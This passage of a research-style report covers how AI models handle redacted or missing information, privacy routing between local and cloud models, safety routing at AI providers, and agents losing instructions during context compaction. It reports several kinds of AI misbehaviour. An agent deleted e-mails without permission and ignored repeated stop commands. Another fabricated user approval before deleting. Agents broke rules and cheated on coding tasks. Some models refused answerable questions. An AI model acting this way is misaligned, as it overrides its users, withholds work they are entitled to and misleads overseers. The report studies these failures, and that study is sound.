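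The models had to answer without seeing the research papers, and a model that doesn't know the correct answer can't tell that the list omits it. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports results from a similar test that fit this explanation. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model in that test, wrongly answered 17% and 21% of the unanswerable questions on two reading tests, but 54% on a medical test. The Qwen models answered at least 90% of the unanswerable questions on every test.

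### Text that leaves out the answer

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to redaction. It started with questions that leading models could answer from a supplied text, then used language models to introduce flaws into the questions or texts. Some edits replaced a price with "an undisclosed sum" or the name of a university with "a leading research university". Others deleted the clause containing the answer. For comparison, it also included harmless cuts, such as removing the month from a date when the question asked only for the year.

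Models handled missing information better than the other five kinds of flaw, which included contradictions and false assumptions. But the prompt told the models to look for flaws and listed the possible reasons for refusing, which ordinary users rarely do. The models also tended to cite missing information when the real flaw was something else, which may have raised their score on texts where information really was missing.

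Across all six kinds of flaw, Claude Sonnet 4, the best model on single documents, refused for the right reason 73.0% of the time with one document but only 36.1% of the time with several. GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but refused more than 60% of the answerable questions.

A company's AI assistant often works from several documents that search software has retrieved. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study conducted largely at Google, examines how language models answer when the retrieved text is incomplete. The study defines a text as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

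Retrieved text made the models less willing to abstain:

| Model | Abstained without retrieved text | Abstained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

The retrieved text produced more correct answers overall, but when it was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Without retrieved text, Gemini declined every question, so it made no errors. With incomplete text, it gave some wrong answers. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text may make a model more confident. If so, a partly redacted record could mislead a model more than an empty one would, although the study didn't test redaction.

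Models that declined whenever the text was insufficient would also lose some correct answers. The leading models answered 35–62% of such questions correctly, sometimes because they already knew the answer and sometimes because they guessed well. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 96.3% of the questions on one multiple-choice reading test correctly. With the passages removed, it still got 67.4%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the deleted text was unnecessary, which is another reason for caution about multiple-choice tests of redacted prompts.

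Models may be better at spotting missing information when that is their only task. Joren and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro only whether a text contained enough information to answer a question, and it agreed with human judgments in 93% of 115 difficult cases. They then used a smaller model's assessment of the text, together with the answering model's own confidence, to decide when to answer. Among the answers given, the share that were correct rose by 2–10%. An organization could run a similar check on a redacted record before asking a model for advice.

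### Abstaining from questions a model can answer

Some abstention has little to do with missing information. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models logic problems with the answer choices "True" and "False". Adding "Unknown" as a third choice lowered accuracy by an average of 19.8 percentage points, even though every problem had a definite answer. Adding an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" instead lowered accuracy by nearly as much. One model's output described its use of "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

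When the researchers removed the extra option and repeated the problems on which the models had abstained, the models got about 66% right. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could have answered all along. But guessing alone would get 50% right. If a model solves a share k of the problems and guesses the rest, then:

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.66, so k = 0.32

By this estimate, the models could solve about a third of the problems on which they had abstained. For the rest, "Unknown" may have been an honest answer. The reason the models gave for abstaining was nearly always that the problem was unanswerable.

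Adding "Unknown" to ordinary multiple-choice questions had little effect, so an abstention rate from one test may not hold for another. The True/False format doesn't explain the difference, because the models abstained about as often when the researchers relabeled the logic problems' answer options as A, B and C.

The newest models are often good at recognizing insufficient evidence, but some are too cautious. *EarthRecord* (November 2026) tested AI agents on questions about changes in satellite images. Twelve questions lacked the evidence for an answer, and each model tried them three times, for 36 attempts per model. The table compares how often models abstained on these questions and on recognition questions, which did have answers.

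| Model | Abstained when evidence was insufficient | Abstained on answerable recognition questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 of 36 | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 of 36 | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 5.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36 of 36 | 29.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 of 36 | 38.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 36 of 36 | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 36 | 0.0% |

GPT-6 Astra declined 25 recognition questions on all three attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time. Astra usually stopped after two or three steps, mostly without looking at an image, so it often declined before checking whether the evidence was there.

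Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol show that a model can recognize insufficient evidence without refusing many answerable questions. But there were only 12 unanswerable questions, so small differences between models mean little. The agents could also search for evidence, which a model reading a redacted record usually can't do.

### Labels, substitutes and silent deletions

How an organization removes a fact may affect whether a model detects that it is missing. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) compared silent deletions with marked ones in *AbsenceBench*. They removed about a tenth of the lines or numbers from poems, number sequences and code changes, then gave models the original and edited versions and asked what was missing.

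Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67 out of 100 when deletions were unmarked and 83 when a label marked each one. GPT-4.1-mini's score rose from 36 to 52, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40 to 62. Marking deletions with a row of underscores, as the MIMIC-IV hospital notes do for identifiers, helped slightly less than using a label with words.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models relate each part of a text to the others. A deleted line leaves nothing to attend to unless a label marks its place. The experiment is only indirect evidence about redacted records, because the models could compare each edited text with the original, which a model advising on a redacted record cannot do.

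The table applies four ways of removing a fact to the earlier patient with a fever after a trip to Ghana.

| Method | What the model reads | Sign that a fact is missing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "came back from [COUNTRY] on 3 March" | The label | Helped in *AbsenceBench*, where models also had the original |
| Vaguer phrase | "came back from a trip in early March" | The vagueness, if the detail matters | *RefusalBench* used similar edits but grouped them with deletions |
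| Silent deletion | "has had a fever since 9 March" | None in the text | Harder to find than marked gaps in *AbsenceBench* |
| False substitute | "came back from Norway on 3 March" | None | No direct test in any of these studies |

A label probably gives a model the best chance of detecting that a fact is missing, and a false substitute probably gives it the worst. This ranking is an inference, since none of these studies compared all four methods on the same cases. False substitutes probably do worst because they supply an answer. Under the definition Joren and colleagues use, a text can be sufficient even if the answer it supports is wrong, so a check for sufficiency could approve the record that mentions Norway. Substitutes that preserve what the task needs, such as an invented patient name, don't have this problem.

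A record full of labels might also lead a cautious model to decline questions that it could answer from the remaining information.

Many of these tests also make a missing fact easier to notice than it would be in a patient's record. If a question asks for a price and the text says "an undisclosed sum", the question identifies the missing fact. But a doctor who asks what is causing a fever may not mention travel. The model then has to realize that travel could be relevant and notice that the record doesn't mention it, which is probably harder.

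*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes the same difficulty for models that check AI-written clinical notes. The checker can quote a wrong dose from the note, but an omission leaves nothing to quote. Labels can't help there, because anyone who knew where to put them would already have found the omission. But an organization that redacts a record knows what it removed and can label the gaps.

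The researchers used an automated search to improve the checker's instructions, and the best version was to list items and check each one. A checklist for feverish patients could include whether the record gives a recent travel history. This would catch a deletion whether or not it was labeled, but the record with the false trip to Norway would pass.

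## Routing requests by how sensitive they are

An organization can also leave a request intact and control which model receives it. The software that does this, called a router, might send a payroll question to a small model on the organization's own computers and a question about French grammar to a larger model in the cloud.

Routing by data sensitivity aims to keep private material away from an outside company. AI providers also route by topic, sending conversations about suicide or computer hacking, for example, to another of their own models that they consider safer for the subject. With topic routing, the provider still receives everything the user wrote.

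### From score to destination

Either kind of router works in four steps:

1. A classifier scores the request for sensitivity or sorts it by topic.
2. The router compares the score with a threshold.
3. It picks the model that handles that score or topic.
4. It passes along some or all of the context, such as earlier messages and files.

*IslandRun* (2025), a design for spreading AI requests across local and cloud systems, first scores a request's sensitivity by matching fixed patterns. A request containing a phone number scores at least 0.8, and one naming a medicine scores at least 0.9. A small local model then rates the content from public (0.2) to restricted (1.0). "What is ibuprofen for?" would score at least 0.9 because it names a medicine, although it reveals nothing about anyone.

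*PRISM* (Zhan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a router that also looks for a name or a word such as "I". It flags Tokyo in "I plan to travel solo to Tokyo" but not in "Which country is Tokyo located in?" It would also flag Tokyo in "I forget which country Tokyo is in."

PRISM sends each request to the cloud model, the local model, or both. When it uses both, the cloud model drafts an outline from a prompt with altered details, and the local model completes the outline using the original prompt. GPT-4o rated the answers 8.14 out of 10 when everything went to the cloud, 5.09 when everything stayed local, and 6.88 with PRISM. A quarter of the 160 prompts in the dataset were general-knowledge questions, so PRISM's score depends partly on how many requests had nothing to protect.

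### The cost of routing errors

In an invented example, an organization receives 10,000 requests, of which 5% are sensitive. Its classifier catches 95% of the sensitive ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| Requests | Total | To the local model | To the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 500 | 475 | 25 |
| Not sensitive | 9,500 | 950 | 8,550 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,425 | 8,575 |

Two-thirds of the 1,425 requests that stay local aren't sensitive and could have gone to the cloud, while 25 sensitive ones are sent to the cloud by mistake. If the local model's error rate is 20 percentage points higher than the cloud model's, routing adds 285 errors (0.20 × 1,425), including 190 on requests that didn't need protection.

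If the organization lowered the threshold, the classifier might catch 99% of sensitive requests but wrongly flag 30% of the others. Only five sensitive requests would leak, but 3,345 requests in total would go to the local model, which would make 669 extra errors. At the first setting, routing added 0.6 errors for each sensitive request it kept local. Lowering the threshold keeps 20 more sensitive requests local but adds about 19 errors for each of them.

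### PAPILLON: a local model consults a stronger one

Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *PAPILLON*, use both models on the same request. Their system, which they presented at the NAACL conference in 2025, works as follows:

1. The local model reads the full request and writes a new one without the private details.
2. The cloud model answers the new request.
3. The local model combines that answer with the original request and writes the final reply.

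One user wanted an e-mail applying for an operations job at Wipro in Noida, India. The local model sent the cloud model a request for a formal e-mail to "a company" about an operations job. The local model could then add the employer and the city to the draft.

To test the system, the researchers built PUPA, a collection of 901 real prompts in which people had given ChatGPT private information. The prompts include job and visa applications, company finances and quoted e-mails. The researchers used 664 prompts to tune the local model's instructions and kept the other 237 for the test.

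A language model judged whether each final answer was at least as good as ChatGPT's original one. Leakage is the average share of a prompt's private details that reached the cloud model.

| System | Answers at least as good | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with the full prompt | 88.2% | 100% |
| PAPILLON (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini) | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone, on the user's side | 81.5% | 0% |
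| GPT-4o-mini with a redacted prompt | 77.2% | 0% |

Redacting the prompt and sending it to the stronger model gave worse answers than using the local model alone, so the local model is the baseline PAPILLON has to beat. PAPILLON beat it by four points, or nine or ten prompts out of 237, which is a small gain in exchange for leaking 7.5% of the private details. The gain is also uncertain, because human raters agreed with the automatic judge on only 65–71% of the answers in a small check.

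Much of the quality came from the local model. PAPILLON still scored 83.8% when the researchers replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored only 64.3% by itself. A local model with a billion parameters did badly on both quality and privacy, scoring 58.0% and leaking 39.3% of the details.

The local model sometimes sent the wrong request. When one user wanted an e-mail rewritten, it asked the cloud model about cheap ways to travel. Another time, it asked for a paraphrase of a message without including the message. The leakage score mainly covers explicit details such as names and companies. Li and colleagues acknowledge that medical conditions are also private but are harder to extract.

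### When the answer depends on a private detail

A peanut allergy is irrelevant to a request for computer code but essential to a request for hiking snacks. Huang, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Need to Know*, trained a small model to make this distinction when it rewrites a request for the cloud. They labeled the details in each training prompt as essential or as private and unnecessary, then scored each rewrite:

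R = −1 if it reveals any unnecessary private detail

R = ρ^α · L otherwise

Here ρ is the share of essential details that the rewrite keeps. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, gives extra credit for the first few details kept, and L lowers the score of long rewrites. When trained without the reward for essential details, the model learned to send very little, and the share of essential medical details it kept fell from 71% to 30%.

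On medical exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B alone got 60.7% right. Consulting GPT-4o through PAPILLON lowered its score to 49.2%, while the trained rewriter raised it to 66.7%. GPT-4o scored 79.5% with the full questions. PAPILLON's requests kept only 62% of the essential details, so the cloud model's answers may have led the local model to wrong ones. But PAPILLON raised the score of a weaker local model, Qwen 2.5 7B, from 47.3% to 59.0%.

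Separating essential details from unnecessary ones would be harder with real patients. GPT-4o had the correct answer when it picked out the essential details, and it had added the unnecessary ones to the questions itself, so nobody can label an undiagnosed patient's symptoms the same way.

The privacy results also depend on how leaks are measured. A comparison of words and meanings found that the trained rewriter leaked an unnecessary detail in 4.2% of medical prompts and 8.0% of general ones. A language model that also checked for what a reader could infer, including by combining several details, found some kind of leak in 68.4% of rewrites.

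### Hiding the values or the whole task

Routing is harder with AI agents because they take many steps and collect new private data along the way. *PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) has the cloud model plan with labels instead of values. For example, to work out what someone has left after paying rent, the cloud model returns "subtract(BALANCE, RENT)". Software on the user's device inserts the real amounts and does the calculation. A local model then sends back a short summary of the result, again with labels in place of private values.

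On simulated airline customer-service tasks with the strictest privacy setting, PAAC completed 64.0% of tasks and leaked 15.7% of the private details. A version of PAPILLON that the researchers adapted for agents completed 54.7% and leaked 94.4%. Without any privacy protection, PAAC completed 84.7%, about 21 percentage points more than with the strictest setting. PAAC also needs the right tools. A cloud model that receives only "CITY" in place of "Lisbon" can't use what it learned about Lisbon in training, so it needs a map or a search tool to plan a trip there.

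A request can reveal what the user is doing even without names or numbers. *Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a health authority dividing scarce supplies among hospitals, which suggests an outbreak. In the paper's tests, a cloud model's first guess about the user's task was right 93–99% of the time even after software had removed the sensitive values.

The PriCon system turns the problem into a mathematically related one on another subject. The hospital problem becomes a search for the cheapest route through a communication network, and the local model translates the solution back. After this change, the cloud model's first guesses were almost never right.

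Every method solved all the test tasks, including PriCon and simple removal of values, so the test can't show whether PriCon's disguise would reduce accuracy on harder problems. Wang and colleagues say PriCon is less suitable for questions that depend on their subject matter, such as the effects of a medicine. A cloud model that reads only about network routes also couldn't point out that some medical supplies expire.

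### Topic routing at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, even if the user had chosen a different model. In the company's tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently.

OpenAI began testing the router that September. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that it worked message by message and switched models only temporarily. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, and The Decoder reported that the switch became obvious only to users who did ask. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that users couldn't turn the router off at the time and quotes one user's complaint about "silent overrides".

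A router that handles each message separately still needs to see the earlier conversation. As OpenAI explains, a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something very different when it follows signs of distress.

By October 2025, OpenAI was sending conversations that showed signs of distress to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected automatic or non-reasoning mode, so that help came faster. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update to the default model also reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. Failing to detect distress does less harm when the default model also handles it well. OpenAI retired these GPT-5 models from ChatGPT in February 2026.

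Anthropic moves flagged requests from its most capable public models, the Claude Fable series, to less capable ones to keep users from using Fable for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists three subjects: offensive cybersecurity, much of the biology that has both harmful and beneficial uses, and some work on developing advanced AI. Cybersecurity requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, and the others go to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes similar switching for Opus 5 and 5.5.

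The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web pages, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. They also flag many harmless requests. Anthropic calls the safeguards "intentionally broad" and doesn't currently recommend Fable for professional biology research.

Users of Anthropic's apps see a notice when the model changes and a label on the answer. They can switch back or turn off automatic switching. If they turn it off, a flagged request pauses the conversation. A biologist who gets a weaker answer therefore at least knows that a different model wrote it.

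The receiving model gets the same request in the same conversation. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, written for developers, describes some exceptions. If Fable has begun a streamed answer, the next model receives the text written so far but not other parts of the output, such as Fable's reasoning. If the answer isn't streamed, the next model starts the answer from the beginning.

Developers have to turn on this switching themselves. Each response then includes the name of the model that wrote it, and a marker shows where the switch happened and which policy category triggered it. For about an hour after a switch, requests in the same conversation may go straight to the second model without a new marker. A reviewer who searches the logs only for markers would miss those answers.

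### What the routing log reveals

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* that a router is one more system that handles users' requests. They propose choosing the model by computing on encrypted requests. This hides a request from the router, but the chosen model still has to read it.

The choice of model can also reveal what a request is about. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (Chen, 2026) surveyed eleven routing systems and cloud platforms and found that at least six could record who sent each request and which model it went to, without storing the text.

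Chen then studied routers on 1.7 million real requests. RouteLLM, which saves money by sending some requests to a cheaper model, sent medical requests to the stronger model 31 percentage points less often than other requests of similar length. The figure is tentative because the language models that labeled the medical requests failed Chen's accuracy check.

An observer who saw 20 RouteLLM decisions per user could distinguish people who often asked medical questions from those who never did, with a score of 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With a router that sorts requests by subject, the score was as high as 0.92. A privacy router's log could reveal even more, because the destination marks a request as sensitive.

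Such a log is of little use to an overseer because it records that a request went to the local model, but not what the user asked or whether the answer was right.

### The split-record problem

Routing can divide the facts of one case among several models, so that no model receives all of them. The hospital in the earlier example has 1,000 feverish patients, of whom 50 have been to a malarial region and 10 have malaria. Suppose 500 people in the town have recently been to that region, and everyone with malaria has a fever.

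| What a model can see | People | With malaria | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever only | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Travel only | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Fever and travel | 50 | 10 | 20% |

Suppose a patient's travel bookings go to a local model because they are private, while her question about a fever goes to a cloud model because it contains no names or places. The hospital tests for malaria when the risk is at least 5%, but neither model has grounds to recommend a test because each sees only part of the case. A reviewer who reads only one of the logs will find a reasonable answer. To notice the missed test, the reviewer needs both logs and a shared case number that links them.

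The same problem may arise within one query. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Fortune (2025) he believed, but couldn't confirm, that GPT-5's router sometimes sent parts of a query to different models and that this led to subtle contradictions.

ChatGPT has a separate space for health conversations, called Health. Health can use context from a person's other chats, but OpenAI says that health information never flows back to them. Someone might mention in Health that they take warfarin, which makes some painkillers dangerous, and later ask about painkillers in an ordinary chat. The model answering there wouldn't have that information.

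In PAAC, the cloud model follows the whole plan without the real values, which the local model has only for the current step. Yuan and colleagues warn that the cloud model may declare a task finished when the result is poor, while the local model may accept a step that breaks the overall plan. The system therefore stops only when both models judge the task complete or it reaches its step limit.

### Ways to bring the facts together

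| Remedy | What the strong model receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing derived facts | A conclusion drawn from the private data | Someone has to know which fact matters |
| Escalating with consent | The full request, if the user agrees | Too many questions, or the wrong person answering them |
| Using a protected environment | The full record | Cost, and reliance on the protection |

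The hospital's local model could send a derived fact with the fever question, such as "recent travel to a malarial region: yes". That would be enough for the cloud model to recommend a test. This works best for questions that the hospital can anticipate. If the local model doesn't classify travel as relevant, it won't send the fact.

When the cloud model needs more information, the system can ask the user for consent to share it. For example, when someone asks a health question in an ordinary chat, ChatGPT may offer to continue in Health, according to OpenAI's help page. In the example with 10,000 requests, the router could ask the user before keeping a flagged request local. If all 950 users with nothing to protect chose the cloud, the system would avoid 190 errors without leaking private information.

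But the router would have to show a consent question 1,425 times, and people who see such questions often may agree without reading them. The question would never appear for the 25 sensitive requests that the classifier missed. The user may also have no right to agree, since many prompts contain someone else's data, such as the quoted e-mails in PUPA.

The third remedy is to run a strong model on servers that the organization controls, where the data already is. Some cloud providers also offer hardware that encrypts data so that even their own staff can't read it. ChatGPT's Health space separates health chats from other chats, but OpenAI still stores them, so it isn't an example of this remedy.

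If the protected model were as good as the cloud one, it could handle every request, and both the 285 extra errors and the 25 leaks would disappear. The organization would have to pay for the hardware and give its reviewers access to the protected records, and it might have to watch for misuse itself.

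## AI agents that lose instructions when their history is summarized

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an AI agent to go through her inbox and suggest which e-mails to archive or delete. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model operate programs on the user's behalf. Yue told the agent "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting e-mails without asking her.

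Yue explained what she thought had happened in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces. The instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software had to summarize the agent's history partway through the task, and the summary left out her instruction. However, she hadn't fully established the cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed something.

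A lost instruction also doesn't explain the whole incident. A screenshot shows that Yue told the agent three times within three minutes to stop, but it kept running commands. She had to run to her computer to stop it. Her messages telling it to stop were new, so an earlier summary could not have removed them.

### How compaction works

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. An agent's window has to hold the user's instructions, everything the agent has written and everything its tools have returned, including the text of every e-mail it has opened. When the window is nearly full, the agent's software replaces the history with a shorter version. This is called compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe the usual procedure:

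1. After each step, the software compares the length of the history with a threshold, typically 90–95% of the window.
2. Once the history reaches the threshold, the software asks a model, usually the one doing the task, to summarize the work so far.
3. The software clears the window and restarts the agent with the summary and an instruction to continue.
4. If the window fills up again, the model writes a second summary from the first one and whatever has happened since.

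Summarizing an agent's history is meant to save space, not to protect privacy, and the full history may still exist on a disk. But if the summary omits an instruction that appeared only in the old history, the agent can't tell from the summary that the instruction existed, just as the reader of a summarized patient record can't tell what was left out.

Yue's instruction was a side constraint, a standing rule on how a task may be done. Side constraints are easy to lose because the task still makes sense without them. A summary that lists the agent's goal, progress and next steps can look complete even if it omits the constraint.

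### An experiment with 460 e-mails

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident with a simulated inbox of 460 e-mails, mostly from the public archive of the energy company Enron. The inbox totaled about 157,000 tokens. The agent used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and the software compacted the agent's history once it passed 100,000 tokens. The user's request included "don't act until I tell you to". Whenever the agent paused, a scripted message told it to keep going, but none of these messages approved a deletion.

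The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted e-mails in 30 of 100 sessions. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, that number fell to 13.

They also checked the summaries. The instruction survived in 25 sessions and was missing in the other 75. Of the 30 sessions with deletions, 28 were among those that had lost it, which leaves two among those that had kept it:

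| Instruction in the summary | Sessions | Sessions with deletions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 75 | 28 | 37% |
| Present | 25 | 2 | 8% |

These figures are less precise than they look because the 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries. The researchers ran the agent up to compaction 20 times, then continued each run five times, each time with a different phrase, such as "Continue." or "Go on." Five of the summaries kept the instruction and 15 lost it.

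The 13 deletions after a reminder show that keeping an instruction doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. In one session, the agent wrote a statement that resembled the user's approval and then deleted an e-mail. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time.

One of the summaries described the task as deleting promotional and spam e-mails, and the agent then deleted 10 e-mails. A reviewer who had only that summary and the list of deletions would think the agent had followed its instructions.

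In *Governance Decay*, Shiyang Chen (2026) tested the cause more directly. Chen gave the model GLM-5.1 a summary that left out a company rule, such as a ban on e-mailing people outside the company, and then asked for something the rule prohibited. The model broke the rule 60% of the time, but never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. It also obeyed the rule in a long history that hadn't been summarized, so length alone didn't cause the violations.

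Across seven models and nine rules, violations rose from 0% with the full history to 30% with a summarized one. Chen deliberately set tight limits on the length of the summaries. With a 300-word limit, 88% of the summaries kept the rule, compared with 23% with a 15-word limit. Agents with more generous limits would probably violate the rules less often.

### How CONPACT measures the loss

Wang and colleagues also built CONPACT, a test suite that measures how often side constraints survive compaction. They wrote 15 constraints, three of each type:

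| Type | What it governs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent may do | Draft e-mails but never send them |
| Information | What it may read, write or pass on | Never write the user's phone number in a file |
| Process | How it reaches an answer | Search the web before answering |
| Preference | Which of several good answers it picks | Use metric measurements |
| Output | The form of its replies | Use bullet points only |

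They inserted each constraint into 50 long histories from each of three settings: ordinary chats, tasks that use software tools, and online research. This gave 750 cases per setting for most of the methods they tested.

CONPACT has two measures. *Retention* is the share of constraints still present in the compacted history, as judged by GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's judgments matched a human's in all 50 hand-checked cases. *Compliance* is the share of cases in which a model then follows the constraint. The researchers tested this by having the model choose between two responses, only one of which obeyed the constraint.

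A model can pick the right response by luck, or because it would have behaved that way anyway. Wang and colleagues correct for this with a measure called effective retention:

effective retention = (c_comp − c_full) / (c_ub − c_full)

Here c_comp is compliance after compaction, and c_full is compliance given a full history that never contained the constraint. The upper bound, c_ub, is compliance when the constraint comes right after the summary, just before the question. A score of 1 means compaction did no harm, and 0 means compliance was the same as if the constraint had never been given.

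For example, with one compaction method on the tool-use histories, compliance was 60.7% after compaction, 46.1% without the constraint and 98.4% at the upper bound:

(60.7 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1) ≈ 0.28

Compaction accounts for only part of the missing 72%. With the constraint at the start of an uncompacted history, compliance was only 65.1%, which would score 0.36 by the same formula. Most of the shortfall in this example therefore came from placing the instruction 100,000 tokens earlier in the history.

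Compaction lowered compliance much more in a second test, where the model wrote its own replies and used tools instead of choosing between two answers. This test is closer to how people use agents. With six of the constraints, compliance was 73.4% with the full history and 31.8% after compaction, close to the 27.8% the model reached with no constraint.

### What 17% retention means

The compaction methods retained 17% of the inserted constraints on average, but the results varied enormously:

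| Compaction method | Tool use | Research | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes individual words | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 (small version), general prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3, general prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, structured prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
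| GPT-5.4-mini, general prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, structured prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The general prompt, from Anthropic's documentation, calls for anything that would help the model continue the task. The structured prompt, which OpenClaw uses, has a separate heading for the user's constraints and preferences. The inbox experiment also used this prompt, and three-quarters of the summaries lost the instruction despite that heading.

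GPT-5.4-mini retained 50% on average, compared with 6% for the other methods, so the overall figure depends heavily on which methods the researchers included. It was the only proprietary model they tested as a compactor, and they tested it on fewer cases with longer histories, of 220,000 tokens. Testing larger models with context windows of a million tokens would have cost too much.

The design of the test may also have lowered retention. The researchers inserted the constraints into finished histories, so the assistant had written its later replies without seeing the constraints. A model summarizing such a history might reasonably treat a rule the assistant had ignored for hundreds of turns as no longer applying. The chats were especially artificial because the researchers joined about 128 separate conversations to make each one.

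To check their results on more natural material, Wang and colleagues collected 126 constraints that people had written in requests for software changes. Coding agents had read these constraints at the start of their work. No method retained more than 28.6% of the constraints.

Yet compliance with these natural constraints stayed between 80% and 86% after compaction. It was 80% even with LLMLingua-2, which retained fewer than 1% of the constraints. Many of the constraints may have required something a model would do anyway, or the rest of the history may have made the right choice clear. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations because they had no histories in which the agent had worked without the constraint.

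### Which instructions survive

Constraints were less likely to survive summarization when the history was longer. Retention on tool-use histories reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens, but the best open-weight method retained only 36% at 100,000. The summaries stayed about the same length regardless of the history's length, so at 100,000 tokens they were on average 182 times shorter than the original.

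A constraint's position mattered almost as much. With gpt-oss-120b and the structured prompt, 36% of constraints survived when they came in the user's first message, 57% in the middle and 80% in the last message before compaction. People who state their rules at the beginning, as Yue did, are therefore most likely to lose them. Repeating a constraint helped, but most of the benefit came from the first 10 repetitions.

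Emphatic wording helped too. Adding "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 24% to 38% with the same method, and "For the rest of this session" raised it to 36%. Using both phrases gave no further gain (37%).

Process constraints survived least often on average, and preferences tended to survive most often. No type had an average survival rate above 36% across the three settings.

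Chen found a sharper difference between rules that models already follow and rules that they can't guess. After compaction, violations of company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, rose by 50 percentage points. Violations of general safety norms rose by only six points, and the models never disclosed a customer's Social Security number because training had already taught them not to. A safety test that covers only general norms would miss most of the problem.

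### Losses that don't lower the score

Salle and colleagues studied larger models on tasks that can take hours. In one, an agent had to rebuild a piece of software from its documentation and a copy that it could run but not read. The request included three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original program.

| Model | Rules missing per summary, of 3 |
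|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 |

The summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and almost two were missing after the tenth. Each new summary drew on the previous one, so a lost rule was unlikely to return.

Some agents cheated, but they began before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't have started it. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may instead have led to the loss of the rules, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it in its summary.

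Compacting earlier, and therefore more often, hardly changed the task scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents kept their work in files and could reread them after each compaction, but the rules existed only in the discarded history. Task scores would therefore give a developer little sign that a compaction method was losing rules. Researchers who judge de-identified hospital notes only by average performance have the same problem.

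Summaries preserved more of real users' instructions than CONPACT would suggest. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found 269 constraints, broadly defined to include descriptions of what the agent should build. The next summary preserved 81% of them. It lost only 6% of the requested features, but 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone, the two groups closest to side constraints. The sessions came from a different coding tool. A second automatic judge put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%.

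Newer models have since replaced all the models in these studies. Opus 4.6 lost far fewer rules than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the newer models may write better summaries, but Salle and colleagues couldn't rule out other reasons for the difference.

### Keeping instructions in a separate list

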